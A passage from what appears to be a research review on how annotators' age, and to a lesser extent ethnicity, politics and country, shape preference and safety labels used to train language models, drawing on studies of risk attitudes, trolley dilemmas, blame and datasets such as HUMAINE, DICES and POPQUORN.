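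- **Medical decisions.** It may be unclear which answer is cautious. A person with an injured knee can risk complications from surgery or risk lasting damage by avoiding it. Older annotators may also know more about the treatments from experience.
- **Requests near a safety limit.** Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. Older annotators might prefer a refusal, but an explanation could prevent an accident. The answer may also depend on moral views and on how much the annotator trusts the user, which questions about personal risk do not measure.

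The questionnaires and tasks described here mostly measure the risks people accept for themselves. An annotator judges advice to a stranger and loses nothing if the advice turns out to be bad. This could make annotators of all ages bolder, or a sense of responsibility could make them more careful. Real and imaginary payments give similar age effects, but this is only partly reassuring because participants in an imaginary gamble are still choosing for themselves.

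Annotators may also consider what suits the user. A 65-year-old who keeps their own savings in cash may think that a 25-year-old has decades to make up a loss and can reasonably buy the shares. The user's apparent age might then matter more than the annotator's. Concern for others could instead widen the age gap in labels. Bagaïni and colleagues found that older people gave up slightly more money for someone else's benefit (r = 0.11), though there were signs that studies with weaker results had gone unpublished. If older annotators are also more protective of a stranger's savings, the age gap in labels could be larger than the gap in their own financial choices.

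Detailed instructions could also narrow the gap, for example if all annotators were told to reward answers that mention risks. Having people of different ages judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions would show how much of the survey difference appears in the labels.

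## Age and moral judgement

In most Western studies, older people are less willing than younger people to harm one person to save several. The difference is small, some Chinese studies find the opposite, and psychologists disagree about the cause. Age may also affect how people blame and punish wrongdoers, but the findings conflict. These differences matter for preference labels when one response accepts a harm or a broken rule to get a good result and the other does not.

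### Sacrificial dilemmas

Most of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which people judge whether it is right to harm one person to save several. In the best-known ones, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch case, you can pull a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, you can stop it only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. Most people would pull the switch but not push the person, although both actions would kill one person to save five.

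Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice a utilitarian judgement, because it follows from counting the lives saved, and refusing it a deontological judgement, because it follows from a rule against harming people. These names describe only the answer, whatever the reasoning behind it. Someone may refuse, for example, simply because the idea is upsetting.

*Age differences in moral judgment* (McNair, Okan and colleagues, 2019) presented 26 such dilemmas to 150 Americans aged 55 to 81 and 152 aged 18 to 25. Participants said whether they would carry out each sacrifice, then rated how morally acceptable it was. On average, the younger group accepted about 14 of the 26 sacrifices and the older group about 10. After adjusting for education, ethnicity and right-wing politics, age group explained about 6% of the remaining variance, which corresponds to d = 0.5. At that effect size, a random older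 participant would accept fewer sacrifices than a random younger one about 64% of the time. The age gap did not differ significantly between dilemmas where the death was a side effect, as in the switch case, and those where it was the means of rescue, as in the footbridge case.

A second experiment, with 136 older and 150 younger people, used four life-and-death dilemmas and four in which only things like money or embarrassment were at stake. On average, older people accepted 1.9 of the four life-and-death sacrifices, compared with 2.4 for younger people, and 2.4 of the other four, compared with 2.7. The overall effect was about d = 0.35. This may be too high, because McNair and colleagues had picked the life-and-death dilemmas that produced the largest age gaps in the first experiment.

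This time the two groups' ratings of moral acceptability did not differ significantly, so these ratings showed an age gap in only one of the two experiments. They are probably a better guide to preference labels than the yes-or-no answers, because annotators judge a response rather than imagining pushing someone.

Leaving out everyone between 26 and 54 also makes age look more important than it would in a pool of all ages. But the participants came from Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic found many of its early crowdworkers, so they may resemble annotators more than the usual laboratory volunteers do.

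### Concern for outcomes and concern for rules

Someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save several may object strongly to harming people or may give little weight to the number of lives saved. Answers to standard dilemmas don't distinguish between these tendencies. Process dissociation measures them separately by adding dilemmas in which the harm outweighs the benefit, such as killing one person to spare five others a minor injury. In these dilemmas, concern for outcomes and objection to harming people both favour refusing.

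The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability U. When it does not, the rule against harm decides the answer with probability D. When neither does, the person accepts the harm. Researchers can then work out U and D from two observed shares:

1. In the added dilemmas, both concerns lead to refusal, so the share refused is U + (1 − U) × D.
2. In the standard dilemmas, concern for outcomes leads to acceptance, so the share refused is only (1 − U) × D.
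3. Subtracting the second share from the first gives U.
4. Dividing the second share by 1 − U gives D.

Suppose Ann and Ben each refuse 60% of the standard sacrifices, so a conventional analysis would treat them as identical. But Ann refuses 80% of the added sacrifices and Ben refuses 95%. Ann's U is 0.20 and her D is 0.75. Ben's U is 0.35 and his D is 0.92, so he cares more than Ann about both outcomes and rules.

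Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, applied the method to critics' argument that people who accept a sacrifice may simply mind harm less than others do. As the title suggests, they concluded that concern for the greater good does play a part.

Cho and Gutchess (2025), in *Age-related Differences in Moral Decision-making*, used process dissociation to compare 65 people aged 18 to 22 with 63 people aged 60 and over. In a conventional analysis, the older group gave more deontological answers, as in earlier studies. Process dissociation showed that older people gave less weight to outcomes (U), while the two groups did not differ in deontological inclination (D). Working memory statistically accounted for the difference in U, and Cho and Gutchess suggest that older people may find it harder to weigh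 harms and benefits.

This conference abstract gives no effect sizes. With groups of this size, the study would also often miss a difference in D smaller than about half a standard deviation, so older people may still have been somewhat more attached to the rule.

Other evidence better fits the explanation that older people are more attached to rules. In both of McNair and colleagues' experiments, older people felt worse while deciding. In the first, these feelings statistically accounted for about 0.8 of the roughly four extra sacrifices that older people refused. In the second, older people also agreed more with rules such as never harming an innocent person, which accounted for part of the gap. The age groups did not differ significantly in numerical skill or in how much they enjoyed thinking. However, most participants failed at least half of the numerical test, so it may have been too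 hard to reveal a difference. The experiments also did not measure working memory.

Questionnaires about general principles show a similar pattern. In *The Consequentialist Scale*, Kosteletos, Zioga and colleagues (2023) asked 415 Greek speakers aged 18 to 67 to rate five statements about rules, such as "Some rules should never be broken", and five about maximizing happiness. The participants who favoured rules over happiness were mostly older. *German validation of three ethics questionnaires* found that support for rules rose with age in a German sample too. It also reports that support for maximizing happiness did not vary with age in the Greek data, which is the reverse of Cho and Gutchess's result.

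Both could be right. Agreeing with a principle requires no calculation, so older people might endorse rules more strongly and also have more trouble weighing consequences in a complicated story. But the questionnaire may work slightly differently at different ages. Among Greeks over 36, the statements about happiness split into two groups, which did not happen among younger people.

If working memory explains the gap between older and younger annotators, the gap should shrink when annotators can reread both responses, and shrink further when the responses spell out the consequences. If the cause is that older people hold more firmly to rules or find harm more upsetting, rereading will not change the gap much.

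### How strong and how consistent the pattern is

Age appears less important in samples that include people of all ages. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) cites an earlier study of trolley problems in which age explained only 1.4% of the variance. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, or d = 0.24 between two age groups of equal size. A random member of the more accepting group would then be more accepting than a random member of the other group about 57% of the time.

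Arutyunova and colleagues compared 327 Russians with 332 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Participants rated 30 sacrifices on a scale from "forbidden" through "permissible" to "obligatory". Ratings fell with age in Russia (r = −0.23), but the correlation in the Western sample was close to zero (r = −0.04) and not significant. However, a test for a steady trend across five age groups showed a decline in both samples.

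Much of the Russian decline happened early in life. People aged 16 to 19 were significantly more accepting than each of the groups aged 25 and over, but those older groups did not differ significantly from one another. Only 27 Russians were 45 or older, too few to detect a modest change later in life. In both samples, older groups called more sacrifices forbidden than younger groups did, but about as many obligatory.

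A sharp drop in utilitarian judgement between adolescence and adulthood also appears in China. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 84 adolescents aged 12 to 16 with 99 students aged 18 to 26 on the switch case. Deciding alone, 77.4% of the adolescents would divert the trolley, compared with 45.5% of the students. After they discussed the case in groups of three and agreed on an answer, the figures were 84.6% and 35.5%.

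Declining working memory is unlikely to explain a change between ages 14 and 21. Jiang and colleagues discuss fuzzy-trace theory, in which adolescents pay more attention to the exact numbers in a story, while adults respond to its general meaning. Adults might reduce the dilemma to "some people die either way", which would make the difference between five deaths and one seem less decisive.

The direction can reverse after early adulthood. Hao and Liu (2016), in *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, gave four trolley dilemmas to 204 people in Beijing, including 62 undergraduates and 49 adults aged 60 to 70. The undergraduates objected most strongly to the sacrifice in the footbridge case, and the older adults were more accepting than the undergraduates in all four dilemmas, which contradicts McNair and colleagues' finding.

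Education could explain some of the conflict between the studies. Only ten of the older adults in Beijing had been to university, whereas in McNair and colleagues' samples, older adults were more likely than younger adults to have degrees. Upbringing could matter too, since an American born in 1955 and a Beijing resident born in 1953 are in the same age group but grew up in very different countries. *German validation of three ethics questionnaires* also cites a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which older people leaned towards utilitarian choices.

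These conflicts are a serious problem for a developer that hires annotators in several countries. An age effect predicted from data on American adults could be reversed elsewhere, and the judgements of older annotators in one country could cancel out those of older annotators in another.

### Ageing or generation

Older people may reject more utilitarian sacrifices because they have aged or because they belong to a more disapproving generation. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018) investigated this with three studies in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*. They noted that religion and concern for others' suffering had declined in recent decades, which might make people more willing to accept such sacrifices.

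| Study | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People of different ages at one time | Age and birth year | Older people accepted less |
| The same people eight years apart | Age and date | No overall change |
| People of the same age, recruited at different times | Birth year and date | The later sample accepted more |

Hannikainen and colleagues conclude that younger generations increasingly accept sacrificing one person to save others, so the difference between age groups is a cohort effect. If ageing caused the difference, people who answered twice should have become less accepting, but they did not.

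An age effect and a period effect together could produce the same three results if people became less accepting with age at exactly the rate that society became more accepting. A cohort effect is the simpler explanation because it does not require this coincidence, but these three comparisons cannot rule out the alternative. Eight years is also a short part of an adult life, and the average change can be zero even when individuals change in opposite directions.

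Attitudes to risk, by contrast, seem to change with age. Dohmen and colleagues found that the same people reported less willingness to take risks as they got older. If both findings are right, today's 25-year-old annotators will be more cautious about money at 60 but about as willing to accept a sacrifice as they are now. The age gap in moral labels would then depend on the annotators' generations.

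### Blame and punishment

Sacrificial dilemmas are rare in conversations with an assistant. Users more often ask who was at fault or how to respond when someone has behaved badly. People judging such cases usually consider both the intent and the outcome.

Some researchers find that older people give more weight to outcomes when judging others. Margoni, Geipel and Hadjichristidis compared adults aged 18 to 36 with adults aged 75 to 98, using stories in which someone causes harm by accident. In some stories the person was careless, as a babysitter would be who served a child nuts after being warned about an allergy. In others the person was blameless, as the babysitter would be if nobody had warned them. According to Medical Xpress (2019), younger adults condemned careless people more severely than blameless ones, while older adults condemned both equally. Older adults were also more likely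 to see carelessness in an accident, which statistically accounted for their harsher judgements. Geipel suspects that cognitive decline contributes. If so, the finding may have little relevance to annotators, few of whom are over 75.

A similar pattern appears in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Players who care about intentions should be more forgiving of an unfair offer if the proposer had no fairer option. *Inequity Aversion in Old Age* (2021) reports that the lack of a fairer option affected older adults' decisions less than younger adults'.

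Minton, Snyder and colleagues (2024), in *Motives Matter More With Age*, came to the opposite conclusion. They argued that older people care more about social harmony and should therefore react more strongly to bad intentions, which threaten it. PsyPost reports that older adults in their study judged more harshly than younger adults did when someone meant harm, even if no harm followed, and more leniently when someone caused harm by accident. The findings may conflict because the studies differed in their participants' ages or in the stories they used. The direction of the effect is uncertain until someone gives the same stories to people across the whole age range.

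People who judge an act more wrong do not always want harsher punishment for it. Lu and Fung (2019), in *MORAL GAIN OR DECAY?*, showed ten stories about offences such as lying to 120 people aged 22 to 75. Older people judged the acts more wrong and connected their views more closely to their moral convictions. But they reported less anger, disgust and contempt, and chose milder punishments. The weaker emotions statistically accounted for the milder punishments. Like Cho and Gutchess's study, this is a conference abstract without effect sizes.

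Lu and Fung's finding about emotion appears to conflict with that of McNair and colleagues, whose older participants felt worse than the younger ones. However, McNair and colleagues asked people how they felt while deciding whether to kill someone themselves, whereas Lu and Fung asked how they felt about a stranger's misconduct. Annotators are usually in a position closer to that of Lu and Fung's participants.

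### Other moral concerns

Moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Evidence is mixed for the common expectation that older people care more about the last three, which would make them stricter about disrespect or obscenity. In one comparison, older people put slightly more weight on harm and fairness, but the difference was only marginally significant. Age had no significant relationship with loyalty, authority or purity.

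The Moral Machine is an online game in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Its best-known result about age is that players tended to save younger characters over older ones. The players' own ages had little effect on their choices, and age was also a poor predictor of respondents' answers in the trolley study that Arutyunova and colleagues cite.

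### Which labels should differ by age

The evidence best supports the prediction that older American or European annotators will be somewhat less accepting than younger ones of breaking a rule for a good end. Suppose a user asks whether to lie on a form so that a sick parent gets treatment sooner. Response A says that lying would be wrong and explains how to appeal. Response B says that the lie is justified because it could prevent serious suffering. The older annotators should choose A somewhat more often. The studies from China suggest that this may not hold everywhere.

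If a manager asks what to do about an employee who inflated an expense claim, older annotators may consider the offence more serious than younger annotators do and still prefer the response that recommends a warning over the one that recommends dismissal. Their labels might then look more lenient than their moral views. The result could depend on whether the instructions ask which response takes the offence more seriously or which gives the better advice.

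Lu and Fung's findings suggest that older annotators will judge offensive language, such as an insulting joke, to be more wrong than younger annotators will. It is harder to predict whether they will also prefer a refusal to a mild rewording, because they may feel less anger about the language. Ratings of real text are a more direct test. For questions of blame, such as whether a neighbour who left a gate open is responsible for a lost dog, the studies conflict too much to predict which age group will be harsher.

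Age should have only a weak effect even where its direction is clear. If half of the annotators under 35 prefer response B, which justifies the lie, and the difference in attitudes (d = 0.24) carries over fully to the labels, about 41% of older annotators will prefer B. In a pool where 74% are under 35, as among the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey, B would receive about 48% of all labels. With the age mix of American adults, it would receive about 44%. Between these two pools, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses would change by only about 0.16.

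The difference will probably be even smaller in practice, because two responses to the same question usually also differ in accuracy, length and tone. Annotators who disagree about the lie may agree that one response is better written.

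## How judgements of model responses differ by age

In the largest study, older and younger people ranked language models somewhat differently. Age also predicted ratings of chatbot safety in one analysis, though in another it mattered less than ethnicity or gender. But when people of different ages chose between two courses of action for someone asking for advice, they gave almost the same answers. Annotators make a similar choice on the savings question, so this result gives little support to the prediction that older annotators will choose noticeably more cautious advice.

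### HUMAINE: comparing whole conversations

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. In their project, called HUMAINE, each comparison had four steps:

1. The participant picked a topic and wrote a message, which went to two anonymous models at once.
2. Both replies appeared side by side, and the participant's next message again went to both models.
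3. After at least three such turns, the participant chose the better model overall or declared a tie.
4. The participant did the same for four narrower qualities: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and trust, ethics and safety.

The median conversation had six turns, so these judgements cover much more text than a typical preference label.

Petrova and colleagues recruited 22 groups, each defined by country and an age band, ethnic group or political affiliation. The age bands were 18–34, 35–54 and 55 and over. Every group supplied at least 1,848 comparisons, so the two groups aged 55 and over, one in each country, supplied at least 3,696 in total. PRISM had only 106 participants aged 65 or over.

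A 25-year-old participant also has an ethnicity and a political affiliation. If the young participants were more often Democrats, for example, a preference common among Democrats could look like a preference of the young. Petrova and colleagues therefore extended the Bradley–Terry formula to include the annotator. For a given participant, the advantage of model A over model B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

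Here θ is a model's overall strength. The term u adds up three adjustments, which describe how far people of the participant's age, ethnicity and politics depart from the average opinion of that model. Another number, ν, allows for ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

With η = 0.2 and ν = 0.22, A wins 54% of comparisons, B wins 36% and 10% are ties.

Participants' preferences varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better among older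 participants and came first in the older groups in both countries.

### How large the difference is

Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about 9.3 places on average, so an average shift of 2.8 places leaves much of the order intact.

Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable. They score each model by its expected total points against the 27 others, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. A half-point gain raises a model's average result against each opponent by less than two percentage points. If ten models lie within one point of each other, that gain could move the model up five places.

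Scores are further apart at the top of the table, but Magistral's overall score was close to those of Grok 4 and Grok 3, so its fall from first to fifth among Americans may also reflect a modest change in votes. Petrova and colleagues picked Magistral to illustrate the effect, and most models probably moved less.

The shifts were about twice as large for age as for ethnicity or politics. Chance alone does not easily explain this difference, since the study collected similar numbers of comparisons from each kind of group, but the statistical method may have widened it. The method shrinks each group's adjustments towards zero, and shrinks them more for characteristics whose groups mostly agree, so it removes more noise from the ethnic and political rankings than from the age rankings. The margins of error may also be too narrow, because the same person could take part several times and the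 formula has no term for the individual.

The parameter τ controls the size of the adjustments and has separate values for age, ethnicity and politics. Unlike the ranks, the value for age would show how much older and younger people's choices differed. Petrova and colleagues give the formula for τ but not the values they obtained.

Before seeing any data, the expected value of τ under their method is about 0.08. If models A and B are equally strong overall, but one age group likes A more than average and B less than average, each by 0.08, A would win about 55% of that group's comparisons, excluding ties. The real value for age could be larger, and other researchers could estimate it from the public dataset.

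### What else could explain the age gap in HUMAINE

As in PRISM, participants chose their own topics, so differences in topic could look like differences in preference. Health was the most common topic, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sport, technology, cooking and the creative arts. Gemini might rank higher among older people simply because they asked about health more often and it answered those questions well. Petrova and colleagues do not report topics by age.

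The age groups also saw different pairs of models. Within each of the 22 groups, software picked pairs whose winner was hard to predict, because those comparisons are the most informative. The ranking formula adjusts for the opponents each model faced, but the percentage of ties is unadjusted.

HUMAINE also found that older people declared more ties, with the share rising from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Older people may see less difference between models, or the software that chose the pairs may have given them more evenly matched ones. Discarding ties would have only a small effect on a dataset, since 100 comparisons would yield about 90 labels from the younger group and 87 or 88 from the older one.

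The pattern of ties also varied with ethnicity and politics. Among Americans, the tie rate for combined groups, such as older Hispanic people, differed by up to two percentage points from the rate predicted from age and ethnicity separately. That is large compared with the 2.8-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups. The main formula does not include these combinations.

All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and would benefit if developers decided they needed demographically balanced samples. The data are public, so independent researchers can check the result. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the data in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* to study disagreement between groups. They found that a mix of models chosen to protect the worst-served group gave that group better results than a mix chosen from everyone's pooled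 votes. But they grouped participants by ethnicity, so their work does not test the finding about age.

### DICES: judging the same conversations

When everyone rates the same conversations, differences in their ratings can't come from having chosen different topics. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) took this approach to study what people consider unsafe. It used conversations of up to five turns in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans rated the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations.

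Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters for poor work. Of the remaining 104, 49 were Generation Z, 28 were Millennials and 27 were Generation X or older. By the usual definitions, the raters in this oldest group were about 43 or over in 2023.

The raters answered 16 questions about each reply, covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rating as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of them, which made 33% of the ratings unsafe. "Unsafe" could therefore mean anything from helping someone commit violence to promoting a brand.

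In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of the 27 raters in the oldest group, 67% called the reply unsafe, compared with 55% of the 49 in Generation Z. With groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. The difference by ethnicity was much larger, with 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters calling the reply unsafe.

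Age also had the weakest association with ratings across all 350 conversations. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divided the agreement among each demographic group's members by their agreement with everyone else. A result of 1 means that people agree with outsiders as much as with their own group. The highest value was 1.05 among age groups, 1.07 among genders and 1.14 among ethnic groups. Each is the highest of several values, so chance would tend to push it slightly above 1 even if the characteristic made no difference.

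Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, estimated a 94% probability that age had a large effect on ratings. They combined the 350 conversations with 990 others that people in the United States and India had rated, which gave them 252 raters in all. Their statistical model estimated how age, gender, ethnicity and education changed the ratings, allowing for some conversations being worse and some individuals being stricter than others.

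The analysis supports an age difference, but it is unclear whether older or younger raters are stricter. According to the text, each step to the next older generation was associated with about 35% fewer "safe" ratings, which would make older raters stricter. But according to the graph's caption, "unsafe" ratings fall with age, which would make older raters more lenient.

A strong age effect is compatible with the weak result from Prabhakaran and colleagues. Suppose older raters call 40% of replies unsafe and younger raters call 30% unsafe, but people within each group disagree about which ones. Age would then predict how often a rater says "unsafe", even though agreement within each group would be low.

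The additional data could also have produced the stronger effect. Aroyo and colleagues balanced the raters by age for the 350 conversations but not for the other 990. Homan and colleagues' statistical model included ethnicity but not country. If the Indian raters were typically older or younger than the American ones, country could account for some of the apparent effect of age.

The effect of age was weaker among East Asian and Black raters than among White and South Asian raters. A developer that measured the age difference in one ethnic group could therefore misjudge it in another.

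### Choosing between two pieces of advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, came closest to testing the prediction about risk, although their main aim was to compare language models with people. They started with 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and the control of emotions. A language model turned each statement into 16 scenarios, each a request for advice with two possible courses of action. Three people checked every scenario, which left 2,262. For each scenario, ten annotators from a pool of 550 then said which action was preferable.

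In one scenario, the user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked their savings or work schedule. Booking at once is the impulsive action. All the annotators who judged this scenario preferred waiting, even though the user would probably miss the offer.

The table gives the share of judgements at each age that favoured the action showing the trait.

| Trait | 18–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55 and over |
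|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 42% | 42% | 41% |
| Empathy | 47% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Assertiveness | 51% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Control of emotions | 48% | 46% | 48% | 51% |

Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the answers as consistent across age groups. Older people chose the impulsive action slightly less often, in line with the surveys of risk attitudes, but the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was only two percentage points. That is within the margin of error, which would be about four points if every judgement were independent and is wider because each person gave about 40 judgements.

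The youngest group chose the empathetic action about five percentage points more often than the oldest group. That gap is slightly larger than its simple margin of error, but it could still be due to chance, because the margin doesn't account for comparing four traits or for repeated judgements from the same people.

The age difference in choosing the impulsive action was far smaller than it would be if annotators' choices differed by age as much as survey attitudes do. In the German panel, people 35 years apart differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in their willingness to take risks. With 43% of the youngest annotators choosing the impulsive action, a difference of that size would reduce the share among the oldest to about 16%, but the actual share was 41%.

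Unlike the survey respondents, these annotators judged what someone else should do, as people do when labelling preferences. That difference could explain why age mattered so little, but Taubenfeld and colleagues did not ask these annotators about their own choices.

The study may understate the effect of age on the savings question for two reasons. First, impulsiveness includes speaking without thinking and often changing plans, as well as taking risks. Someone who wants to put $20,000 into one company's shares may have thought about it for months rather than acting on impulse. Second, Taubenfeld and colleagues designed some scenarios to have a clear answer, and an age difference cannot appear where everyone agrees. If half of the scenarios were like this, a four-point gap in the others would shrink to two points in the average.

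Annotators under 35 gave about 16% of the judgements, and those aged 55 and over gave about 22%. This pool was much older than the InstructGPT contractors, but it was assembled for research, and developers may still train models on judgements from younger annotators.

### Style or substance

An age gap in preferences could come from taste, such as a liking for short or friendly answers, or from values, such as how much risk is acceptable. Suppose, on the savings question, response A is long and carefully qualified, while response B is short and upbeat. A young annotator who chooses B may approve of buying the shares or may just prefer B's style, and the label is the same either way.

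A reward model trained on many such labels could learn to favour either short, upbeat answers or bold ones. A preference for short, upbeat answers would also apply to recipes and emails, but a well-written recommendation to diversify could still score highly. A preference for boldness would change which advice the model favours, but only on questions that involve risk.

Most of the disagreement in HUMAINE is probably about taste or how well the models did the task. About 71% of the conversations were requests for information, while 10.5% were about personal advice and 2.2% were about help with decisions. Two people can disagree about which model explained the offside rule better without having different values. Participants could see how quickly each model replied, which may have influenced some of them.

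Younger people may have liked Magistral because they care more about how smoothly a conversation flows. Across all ages, it ranked second for flow, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. But Petrova and colleagues do not give these rankings by age, and younger people may instead have thought that Magistral did the task better.

The age groups were about equally decisive about communication style, with ties in 17% to 20% of comparisons. On task performance, ties rose from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. Experience with chatbots, which they did not adjust for, could explain the gap. If so, the gap would not be an effect of ageing and could shrink as older people use chatbots more.

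Taubenfeld and colleagues asked annotators to compare two actions described in a few words, so length and tone could have little influence on their answers. These answers hardly varied with age. Together with HUMAINE's results, this suggests that age affects taste more than it affects views on what people should do. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different people and questions, and a shift in rank cannot be converted into a percentage of choices. In other experiments, people aged 51 to 60 gave lower helpfulness ratings, and judgements of fairness differed by age.

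Researchers could test whether age gaps in preferences come from the advice or its style by writing each piece of advice in two styles. For a question about savings, annotators would first compare a cautious answer with a bold one of the same length and tone, then compare short and long versions of the cautious answer. An age gap in the first comparison would be due to the advice, and a gap in the second would be due to the style.

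### Which predictions have been tested

**Risk.** The result for impulsiveness partly tests the prediction. The difference is in the predicted direction but small enough to be due to chance. None of these studies reports whether older people prefer more cautious answers about investments, dangerous hobbies or medical treatment. HUMAINE's data include a subject for each conversation, so researchers could compare the age groups' choices on finance and health, but they would also have to establish which of the two models gave the more cautious advice.

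For requests near a safety limit, DICES provides the most relevant evidence, but its raters judged one reply at a time. Someone who considers an explanation of toxic cleaning products slightly unsafe may still prefer it to a refusal that lectures the user. Knowing which generation gives more "unsafe" ratings would therefore not show which generation prefers refusals.

Lu and Fung's findings suggested that older people would judge offensive language to be more wrong. DICES is well suited to testing this, since about 22% of its 350 conversations concern race and another 10% concern gender. The oldest group judged the lynching reply more strictly, which fits the prediction, but one conversation with so few raters is very weak evidence.

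These studies do not test whether older annotators are less willing to approve of breaking a rule for a good end, such as lying to get a sick parent treated sooner. Petrova and colleagues asked HUMAINE participants about trust, ethics and safety, but 65% of those comparisons were ties, and they do not report the answers by age. They concluded that open conversations seldom raise ethical questions and recommended using scenarios written to raise them.

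**Blame and punishment.** Some of Taubenfeld and colleagues' scenarios involve conflict, such as whether to confront a coworker who is spreading lies. In these scenarios, the oldest group chose the assertive action three points less often than the youngest, a gap within the margin of error. This fits Lu and Fung's finding that older people prefer milder punishments, though confronting someone is different from punishing them.

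A direct test of the moral prediction would need only an ordinary sample size. Reliably detecting the predicted gap on the question about lying on a form (50% against 41%) would take about 480 people in each age group if each person judged one pair of responses. HUMAINE recruited many times that number.

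## Other demographic differences, and how they compare with differences between individuals

Ethnicity and politics often predict how people label offensive language, particularly when the text is about race. Gender and education usually matter less. But all of these characteristics, even combined with age, predict little about how a particular person will label a text. People also give different answers on different occasions, which can make two groups with the same preferences look different.

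Most of this evidence comes from ratings of posts and comments written by people, so it is only a rough guide to how annotators would compare model responses.

### Offensive language

In two online studies for *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked participants of varied backgrounds and politics to rate the toxicity of posts containing anti-Black language, African American English or vulgar language. More conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call the anti-Black posts toxic but more likely to call African American English toxic. These two differences could cancel out in a dataset containing both kinds of post.

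Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, used text that was not specifically about race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people recruited through Prolific to match the United States population by age, sex and race. In one part, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The table shows by how many points some groups' ratings differed, after adjustment for the comment and the other characteristics.

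| Group | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.18 |
| White | Asian | −0.10 |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | −0.41 |
| Women | Men | −0.02 |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.05 |
| Aged 25–29 | Youngest group | −0.19 |
| Aged 60–64 | Youngest group | +0.31 |
| Over 65 | Youngest group | +0.12 |

Ratings did not differ significantly by gender or education. People aged 60 to 64 rated the same comment 0.49 points more offensive than people aged 25 to 29 did, which seems to support the prediction that older people judge offensive language more severely. Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people may be less used to how people write on Reddit. But people in their early fifties were about as lenient as those in their thirties, and ratings were lower again after 65.

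These differences are less certain than the significance tests suggest. Pei and Jurgens's statistical model allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being stricter than others. It therefore treated one strict person's 50 ratings almost as if 50 people had given them. Each of the ten age groups contained only about 25 people on average, so a few strict people could noticeably raise a group's average. If individuals' average ratings have a standard deviation of half a point (an assumed figure), the gap between two groups of 25 has a standard error of about 0.14, roughly three times the published one. Most of the age differences would not survive this correction. The 0.49-point gap probably would, although it is exaggerated by picking the highest and lowest of ten groups.

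In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed the same ratings with a model that gave every annotator a personal baseline. No demographic characteristic then had a clear effect of its own, and the same was true in a hate-speech dataset with 1,385 annotators. The analysis could still have missed modest but real effects, such as one of age, because it tested up to 5,264 possible effects at once with a method that pulls small or uncertain ones strongly towards zero.

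Two combinations involving age did remain. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the hate-speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, but older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. A developer who recruited more older annotators without considering their politics could therefore raise or lower the ratings.

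Country may matter more than age. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), annotators judged whether tweets were sexist. Age, gender and education made no significant difference, but annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of calling a tweet sexist. If half of the comparison group called a tweet sexist, about 6% of the African annotators would. A ratio this extreme may be based on only a few people. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, and demographics and everything else accounted for the other 8%.

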